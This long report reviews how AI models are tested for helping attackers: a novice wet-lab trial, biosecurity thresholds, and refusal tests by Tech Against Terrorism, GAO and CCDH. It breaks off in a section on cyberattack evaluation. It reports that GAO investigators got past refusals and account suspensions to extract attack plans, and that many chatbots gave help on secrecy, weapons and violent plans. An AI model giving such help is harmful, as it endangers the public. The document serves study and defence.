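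For models that pass, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. If researchers found some, they could use a few expensive trials to interpret the results of hundreds of cheap tests. The idea is promising, but so far SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial large enough to count. Even if the approach worked, the cheap tests would predict only success in the laboratory.

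SecureBio has an obvious interest in defending tests that it builds and runs, but its list of their weaknesses is about as thorough as any critic's. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both want laboratory trials and differ mainly over how much to conclude while such trials are still rare.

### What companies test now

Companies and outside testers have since moved beyond question-and-answer tests. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's aim as testing whether a model expands harmful capabilities, as well as whether it knows biology. SecureBio's newer tests give AI agents whole tasks, such as designing proteins with specialised software, writing code for a laboratory robot or rebuilding a published biology tool from the paper that describes it. On the rebuilding task, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance.

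| Part of a biological plot | What the recent tests cover |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Question sets, including VCT |
| Design on a computer | Tasks for AI agents |
| Getting materials | The DNA-screening task; plans on paper |
| Hands-on work | Code for a laboratory robot; questions about failed experiments |
| Delivery | Written questions, if anything |
| Staying undetected | Almost nothing beyond the screening task |

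Most of this testing happens on a computer because companies can repeat it there for every release. Writing robot code is a step towards the physical work, but someone still has to own the robot and supply it. The screening task covers one automated check, only a small part of staying undetected. It does not test whether plotters could avoid detection by the friends, shopkeepers and undercover officers who exposed so many plots.

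Anthropic has also changed the kind of attacker it tests for. Its policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The higher, CB-2, covers replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as meeting the lower threshold. Anthropic's new evaluations therefore focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up.

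The latest example is a planning exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

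But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. An expert team could therefore save weeks of reading and still end up with a plan that wouldn't work. The time savings are also estimates and opinions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no AI.

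Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what score would have changed the decision. Ho and Berg made a similar complaint about the 2025 trial, for which Anthropic published a number but not enough detail to interpret it.

Less is public about Google. In 2025, Ho and Berg found that its biology evaluations were less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and most of them were question sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since become the first model to beat all of SecureBio's experts on VCT, so question sets alone would now provide little information about how much help Google's models could give.

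Testing whether AI helps experts makes sense if experts are the most likely attackers. SecureBio suspects that the first person to carry out a biological attack with AI will be someone who could almost have done it without AI, and the 2001 anthrax letters are consistent with this. But the people in START's records who pursued chemical or biological weapons generally lacked the relevant skills. To stop attackers like them, Anthropic now relies on safeguards in Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, and gives access to Mythos itself only to organisations it has vetted. It no longer relies on its models being incapable of helping.

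## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

High scores on written questions don't show that a person can do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested this directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or were short.

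### Eight weeks at the bench

The researchers advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. They accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so the "novices" were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. Participants earned an hourly wage and could earn a bonus.

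The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. Both groups could search the web, watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but could not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps. The AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group.

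The five tasks represented parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The materials were low-risk. No task used the product of another, so nobody carried out the whole process.

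Participants received a goal for each task but had to find a method themselves, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work before anyone assessed it. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial, but before they learned which participants were in which group.

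### What the novices managed

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks, and the last row comes from Hong and colleagues' paper:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
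| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, and this difference was significant (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for this. If AI had no real effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 19% of the time.

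The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people are counted at every step and nobody can complete a late step without the early ones. A single early lead can therefore show up in many steps.

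Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at the furthest step each person reached in each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, even if only slightly.

The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the measure they had registered, because they designed the pooled analysis after the trial. Still, it is the best single estimate of the effect, and far below the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang found when novices worked on a computer.

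### Too few completions

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8% and put it ahead.

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting that effect reliably would have taken about 900 participants.

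The data on the core tasks are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. But the data are strong evidence against a very large effect. Allowing for chance, the AI group's true completion rate was probably no higher than about 13%, far below the 40% the researchers had planned for.

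### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions. ("Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate predictions.)

| | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
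| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But they mainly misjudged novices' ability rather than AI's effect. Their medians imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply it would make success twice as likely. The virologists' ratio is closer to the trial's pooled estimate, though the trial can't rule out either.

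The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

This was a small change for such a surprising result, but probably a reasonable one, because the trial covered only one group of users, one generation of models and one part of what an attacker would have to do. The forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only roughly double the risk, which makes sense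 if other barriers remain or if much of the risk comes from accidents by people who already have the skill.

### Wrong advice as well as inexperience

The results may have been disappointing because a chatbot can't teach manual skills, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

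But the AI group may not have used the models well. Two in five never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Still, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and neither did those who uploaded more images. These are only correlations, and struggling participants may have asked for more help.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND to read the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks, and found another explanation. They concentrated on the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right way to join them, which is a purely computational problem.

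According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group had a plan in their last attempts that could have worked. The original analysis recorded 56 as having requested the right pieces, but many participants had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people completed the task, the original coding made hands-on skill look like the obstacle for the other 44. Those 12 were 41% of the people with a workable plan, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

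If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a good plan and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better at the laboratory work. Even then, only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks unless AI also helped more with that task.

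The distinction affects how long the trial's results will stay reassuring. Lack of practice will still slow novices down next year, but a newer model can give correct advice where an older one was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues write that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), another group at SecureBio, question how much protection lack of practice offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think biosecurity experts rely too much on the assumption that outsiders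 can't do the basics.

The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although people had thought of this as a skill that mentors pass to students. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete three tasks within eight weeks, even though they had the equipment and materials. Some may have needed only more time, which a patient plotter might have.

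### Newer models

The AI group started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now more than a year old and several generations behind. No comparable randomised trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote of such trials as yet to be done. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the chats.

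The British government has also studied models released by October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success "almost five times more likely", but odds differ from probability. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group had, which is less than three times the share.

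Writing a procedure is also easier than carrying it out. The institute's laboratory tests of some AI-written procedures show that the instructions were sound, but they don't show that the non-experts could have followed them.

Transformer also quotes the institute as finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. Some of Active Site's participants also succeeded with AI, but slightly more succeeded in the group without it. To show uplift, the institute would have to publish how many succeeded in each group. It has said it hopes to release more of its laboratory results.

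Companies release new models faster than trials like this one can test them. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes on the blog of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new leading models came out while the trial was under way. He proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. If a trial then finds a problem, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it has already released, provided it still controls the model. It can't do this for copies that people have downloaded, because it can't recall them.

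The trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the question sets, so money is apparently not the main obstacle. But the trial took four people more than a year, and Righetti thinks too few people can organise such work. The post therefore recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since reliable filters take months to develop.

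The trial's format is easier to copy than its staffing. It followed CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials in medicine, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also cites. Standard reporting would let researchers compare models from year to year if they kept the tasks and training the same. Even then, people are getting better at using AI, so a higher success rate in 2027 might come from better models, more practised users or both.

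### People who are already trained

Some biosecurity researchers think novices are the wrong people to test. A trained biologist can ask precise questions, spot a wrong answer and do the laboratory work, so better models should help trained people first. If companies wait until novices succeed, they may act long after more skilled people have become able to use AI to cause harm.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices, but AI could still add more risk by helping trained attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 million adults without training in biology and 500,000 with it, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. On average, that gives 100 untrained attackers and 0.5 trained ones. If AI doubled an untrained attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.01. If it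 raised a trained attacker's chance from 1% to 10%, the expected number would rise by 0.045, more than four times as much.

Different numbers would reverse the result. The objection is right that a weak effect on novices is little evidence about the risk from experts, but that doesn't show novices are unimportant.

The trial doesn't show how much training matters. AI's effect on how well participants grew cells did not differ detectably with their experience of biology, but the researchers had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference.

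METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though it acknowledges that these will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and their experience varies widely. One solution is to compare each expert's performance on one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half of the experts starting with AI. A harder problem is deciding what counts as success, because the worry is that experts will use AI to make something new, and there is no agreed standard for judging that.

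### What the laboratory left out

The participants faced fewer obstacles than a real plotter would. They had a fully equipped laboratory, the right materials and a legal reason to be there. They didn't have to deceive a supplier, explain the work to a neighbour or worry about the police. Hong and colleagues list getting materials and setting up a laboratory among what they excluded, and warn that the results don't show that participants could have completed the whole process on their own.

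| Part of a plot | In the trial |
|---|---|
| Planning the work | Tested, for each task separately |
| Hands-on skill | Tested |
| Getting materials | Researchers supplied them; participants chose from a list |
| Finding premises and equipment | Researchers supplied them |
| Staying undetected | Not needed |
| Delivery | Absent |

The researchers had to leave these things out for the experiment to be fair. If half the participants had failed to find a supplier, the trial would have revealed less about laboratory skill. But a novice's chance of making a weapon would be lower than 5% or 7%, because they would also have to join the tasks together, obtain everything and avoid attention. The relative effect of AI could be larger or smaller than in the trial, since AI might also help a plotter plan purchases or might encourage them to order something suspicious.

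Failure also had no consequences for the participants. They could try again the next day and have some of their work checked within 24 hours. Khaled Khayat, by contrast, gave up on making an explosive in Sydney because he thought it was too dangerous, and Aum Shinrikyo's members used a product that had failed their own test. A chatbot might make a frightened plotter more persistent or a secretive group more honest with itself, but a trial with safe tasks and independent judges would not detect either effect.

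Saving time would also matter more in a plot than it did in the trial. Growing cells six days sooner made little difference to a participant, who had the laboratory for the full eight weeks. For a plotter in a rented room, it would mean six fewer days in which a visitor might notice the equipment.

The rule against contacting other people matters most for the comparison with real plots, because GovAI worries that AI could replace the risky conversations that exposed many plotters. Active Site compared AI with the internet, and neither group could ask a person. A third group with a human mentor and no AI would have shown how close a chatbot comes to replacing a mentor.

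## Tests of whether chatbots refuse a would-be attacker

The novices in Active Site's trial used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The public gets the filtered versions, so how much a model helps a would-be attacker depends on what it refuses to answer as well as on how useful its answers are. Refusal tests measure how often a model refuses such a person's requests.

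A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that refuses 99 requests in 100 may give dangerous help in the one it answers. Refusal scores also go out of date quickly, because a company can tighten or loosen the safeguards on a model it has already released. Safeguards can also be weakened or removed, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that no current system is immune to misuse.

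### What 27 models answered

Tech Against Terrorism, which also keeps the tally of AI-assisted plots, published a refusal test in July 2026 that it calls the first built specifically for terrorist misuse. The group had listed 152 ways terrorists might misuse AI (151 according to its press release). It tried 26 of them on 27 models from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

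Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that about a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Full refusals made up 57%. In another 15%, which the organisation calls "hedged compliance", the model began by refusing but then supplied the content. Since 43% of responses were not full refusals, roughly one in ten were neither full refusals nor much more useful than a search.

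The comparison with web searches is the best feature of the design. For each request, the testers automatically ran equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference. This addresses the usual defence that the information was already public, which OpenAI offered after the Las Vegas explosion.

On CBRN weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate detail that an attacker could have acted on. One answer is a low threshold, because each model gave about 90 responses and a model that gave a single such answer counts the same as one that answered everything.

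Two of the 27 models were versions with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They don't explain the overall result, because leaving them out would raise the share of full refusals only from 57% to about 61%, assuming every model gave about the same number of responses.

The help a plotter gets also depends on which chatbot they use, and an average over 27 models doesn't show that. Only four of the 27 were closed models, which people can use only through a company's own service, yet several of the known plotters used one of these, ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. A plotter who tried several chatbots could get more help than the average suggests, and one who used only Claude would probably get less.

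Every request was a single question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism therefore calls the results a conservative floor and says the real-world risk is higher. The results do seem to be a floor for what a persistent user could extract on the subjects tested. It is less clear that the real-world risk is higher, because a long conversation also gives the company more chances to notice misuse, and an answer that impressed a grader might have made no difference to a plot. Nobody knows whether the 126 untested kinds of misuse would have produced more refusals or fewer.

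### Explosives refused, secrecy answered

The models were much stricter on some subjects than on others:

| Subject of the request | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Explosives | Refused about 80% |
| Edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons, getting firearms | Refused about a third |
| Operational security, agentic planning, autonomous operations | Complied with about two-thirds |

"Operational security" means keeping a plan hidden from anyone who might stop it. "Agentic" describes AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The testers gave the models no tools, so the results show whether a model would answer questions about such operations, not whether it could carry one out.

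If the 26 subjects were tested equally, each got about 95 responses, or three or four from each model. Sampling error could easily explain small differences in the ranking of individual models, but the gap between explosives and the other subjects is too large for that.

This is nearly the opposite of the pattern that would make sense given the record of real plots. More than half of the American plots in START's table were discovered while the plotters were still only talking, and secrecy is one of the subjects the models helped with most readily. They were strictest about explosives, although European police already seem to stop a larger share of bomb plots than of knife plots. GovAI suspected that safety evaluations studied detection too little, and these results suggest that companies' safeguards have a similar gap.

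It is less clear how much the gap matters, since advice can't stop a boastful attacker from talking, and asking a company's chatbot for it leaves a record. Companies would also find it hard to refuse far more of these requests, because journalists, dissidents and people hiding from violent partners have good reasons to ask about privacy, whereas few people need to know how to build a bomb.

The low refusal rate for edged weapons adds little to the danger, even though most recent jihadist attacks in Europe were stabbings, because people already know how to use a knife. Advice on getting firearms could matter more, particularly in countries where guns are hard to buy. Even there, the plotter has to approach a seller, who may be an informant, as the Fort Dix group's seller was.

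### The GAO investigation

In spring 2026, GAO investigators spent hours questioning each of the four most used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), as a patient user would. GAO dated its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 16 October 2026 and released it to the public on 18 November.

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. All four produced a plan in under 12 hours, and each plan named specific places. Both bombing plans gave an exact date and time. One grid plan gave a season, and the other gave no timing.

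The requests triggered safeguards, including refusals, removed text and suspended accounts, on every platform, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO doesn't say which company's chatbot produced which plan. The results couldn't be used to rank the companies anyway, because each chatbot was tested only once and the tests used two different scenarios.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that quotes the full report, adds that the investigators' first, prewritten requests failed on all four platforms, so a test that ended there would have recorded four refusals. This is good support for Tech Against Terrorism's view that single questions understate what a user can get, though four cases can't show by how much.

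GAO also did more checking than is usual in refusal tests. According to Brinsa, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies. They looked for the suggested materials in person, checked whether buying them would trigger reporting requirements, and visited some of the suggested locations. The check on reporting requirements is one of the few parts of any of these tests that addresses how a plotter might be noticed while acquiring materials.

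GAO's investigators built nothing, and they could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. According to Brinsa, they called a plan viable if someone with the chatbot's information could probably carry it out. That definition does not account for traffic, weather or the police. Since police and informants stop most known plots, a plan could meet this definition and still have a poor chance of success.

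Some of the plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong places and that in another, high walls would have hidden the targets. One chatbot proposed a convention centre on a date when it had no event. A plotter could have found these errors by visiting the sites, but a visit is another risk of being noticed.

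On the report's web page, GAO says the information was not new, but the chatbots combined it into viable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. If so, the chatbots helped more with speed than with knowledge. But nobody in the four tests did the same planning without a chatbot, so the time saved is a judgement rather than a measurement. GAO also notes that the time would vary with the user's experience.

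The companies did not reject the findings outright. Mascaro reports that Anthropic took the result seriously but could not verify it, and that Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

In a letter to GAO that Brinsa describes, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that only three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. Yet GAO got a plan out of the conversation. The three bad responses may have contained most of what mattered. Or many acceptable answers may have added up to an unacceptable plan, in which case grading responses one at a time, as most refusal tests do, would miss the problem.

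After the testing, one company suspended the investigators' account and two others deleted parts of the chats. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A suspension at that point would be too late to stop a real plotter unless the company also told the police. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by its own count, made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and that it announced new limits on ChatGPT's answers about violence and weapons. It isn't public how many of those referrals concerned terrorism or prevented any harm.

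### Chatbots and would-be attackers aged 13

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran another test in 2026 with the broadcaster CNN and published it as *Killer Apps*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys to open accounts on ten popular chatbots, including two that people use mainly for companionship.

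ASIS International reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped the would-be attacker in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

These rates are not directly comparable with Tech Against Terrorism's, which look far better, because the two tests counted different things. The journalist Greenberg writes that the CCDH researchers asked about locations and weapons and looked for "actionable information". A building's location can be actionable even if it is on any map. Tech Against Terrorism's figure of a third counts only help beyond what a web search provides, so the CCDH figures are better evidence about whether a chatbot will go along with a violent plan than about uplift.

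Testing with children's accounts makes sense because some European teenagers got caught by asking strangers such questions online. A chatbot that answers those questions could remove that risk of getting caught without making the teenager more skilled.

The CCDH also recorded whether a chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence. Claude did so in 76% of its responses, and ASIS International says it often added details of a crisis helpline. No other chatbot discouraged users consistently. The other tests don't measure discouragement, which matters because some plots end when the plotter changes his mind, and a flat refusal may do nothing to change it. The users in this test were researchers, so it is unknown whether a chatbot's discouragement works on someone who intends violence.

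### From a useful answer to a successful attack

No one in these tests tried to carry out what the chatbot had suggested. Graders can therefore say that an answer looks helpful, but such an answer can still make no difference for several reasons.

A chatbot that doesn't refuse may still give a wrong answer. Tech Against Terrorism checked the accuracy of answers about CBRN weapons and explosives, and GAO checked part of each plan. But even experts reading a plan can miss errors that would stop the work in practice. In Active Site's trial, the models refused nothing, yet most of the AI group still ended up without a workable plan for the DNA task.

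The plotter may also be unable to use a correct answer. Khaled Khayat had a video and a coach willing to answer questions, but still gave up on making an explosive. A refusal test would have scored the coach as fully compliant.

A chatbot's effect also depends on whether the plot would have failed without its answer. In a made-up example, a third of plotters who ask a chatbot for help get a useful-looking answer. For one in five of those, the answer is correct and within their ability, and for one in five of that smaller group, it was the only thing missing. The answer would then decide the outcome for one in 75 of the plotters who asked. The true fractions could be much higher or lower. Refusal tests measure only the first of the three, and they use questions written by testers rather than by plotters.

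Hadley's reply to this kind of calculation is that small nudges from a chatbot add up over a long exchange. The chatbot may correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt or simply treat the plan as serious. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for a single answer that turns someone who can't build a bomb into someone who can. A cumulative effect seems plausible for people who are radicalising alone, but it would be very hard to detect with tests made of single questions, including his own organisation's.

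### Conventional weapons or CBRN?

The GAO scenarios and most of the CCDH questions concerned ordinary weapons. Ryan Brobst, of the Washington think tank the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, believes AI companies have neglected such weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, he notes that terrorists kill thousands every year with guns and explosives. The leading American companies have hired CBRN specialists, discussed CBRN threats repeatedly in their risk reports and funded outside work on them, but he sees little similar effort on conventional attacks. He wants companies to hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons too, and to consider how likely a threat is as well as how bad it would be.

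Hadley makes much the same complaint about governments. Western governments want companies to submit new models for security review, but Tech Against Terrorism says the reviews mainly target cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. Hadley argues that speculative catastrophes are drawing attention and money away from harms already happening.

"Neglect" may be too strong a word for the US government's response. GAO chose two conventional scenarios, and Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans January hearings on AI risks. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reports that the House has also passed a bill requiring yearly assessments of how terrorist groups use generative AI, though the Senate had not voted on it by March 2026.

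To show what is at stake, Brobst compares attacks of the same general type. In 2015, the San Bernardino attackers killed 14 people and the Islamic State attackers in Paris killed 130. He attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can assist with. But the Paris attackers also had a network behind them, and a chatbot can't supply accomplices. Brobst also cites the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people in 1995, but he says the bombers had learned partly from military training, so the attack is poor evidence for what information alone can do.

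The case for putting CBRN first is that a rare attack could kill far more people than all the common ones, and Brobst agrees that such threats deserve attention. Priorities should depend on how much AI adds to each risk. If conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI raises that by 2%, 100 more people die each year. If AI raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in 100,000, the expected increase is also 100 deaths a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to say which increase is larger. The biological threat isn't purely hypothetical, since ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons.

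However, this argument applies mainly to biological weapons, and perhaps nuclear ones. It is much weaker for chemical weapons, which account for most of the CBRN attacks in START's database but can't start an epidemic. Brobst points out that some attacks with explosives have killed more people than the worst chemical attack by terrorists.

In the benchmark, the models refused most requests about explosives, which are conventional weapons, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Hadley's explanation that developers guarded against the questions they expected fits these results better than the idea that companies protect against CBRN and ignore everything else.

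Companies can test both. Tech Against Terrorism funded its own benchmark, and running a few thousand more questions costs little compared with a laboratory trial. Choosing what to refuse is harder, because a chatbot that refuses more questions about guns, knives or privacy will turn away hunters, cooks and journalists far more often than terrorists.

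## Evaluations built from the stages of an attack: the example of cybersecurity

Tech Against Terrorism took its test questions from a list of ways terrorists might misuse AI, and GAO chose its two scenarios after talking to experts. An evaluator could instead start with the stages of an attack that attackers find hardest. Google DeepMind tried this in March 2025 for cyberattacks, which are far more common and better documented than terrorist plots.

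### Google DeepMind's four steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, divide an attack into seven stages that the defence company Lockheed Martin had already defined. They then work in four steps:

1. Collect real cases. The team studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents, and picked seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI.
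2. Estimate which stages cost attackers the most time, money and expertise.
3. Choose tests that show whether a model could make those stages cheaper.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into an estimate of how much the model lowers the cost of each type of attack.

The researchers reason that sophisticated attacks have been out of most people's reach because some stages take so many resources, so a model that greatly reduced the resources needed could let many more people carry them out. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

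For the second step, the researchers used a survey and investigators' records of past breaches. In the survey, ten of Google's security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, assuming a typical Google security expert did the work without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
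|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Achieving the final goal | 5 | 17.6% |
| Breaking in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8.3% |
| Controlling them remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing them | 2 | 3.2% |

The middle column adds up to 34, so a typical attack had two or three bottlenecks. These estimates are rough, and a single case can distort them. Leaving out SolarWinds, a huge espionage operation discovered in 2020, lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

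A bottleneck in this sense is different from a binding constraint, because the costs of each stage add up while the chances of passing each stage multiply. If a model did all the tool preparation for free, the average attack would cost about 36% less. But the attackers' chance of success might hardly change if they could already afford that work and defenders usually caught them later. The survey also covered only famous attacks that succeeded, so it can show what success costs but not where most attempts fail. In START's data, by contrast, outsiders had stopped most of the plots.

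### Eleven of 50 challenges

For the third step, the team took 50 hacking challenges from an outside company's unpublished collection, so the answers were less likely to be in the model's training data. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. That model is now several generations old, so the score is only of historical interest.

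The results by skill are more useful. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues published only percentages, but these fit the counts below if each challenge tested one skill:

| Skill | Success rate | Likely count |
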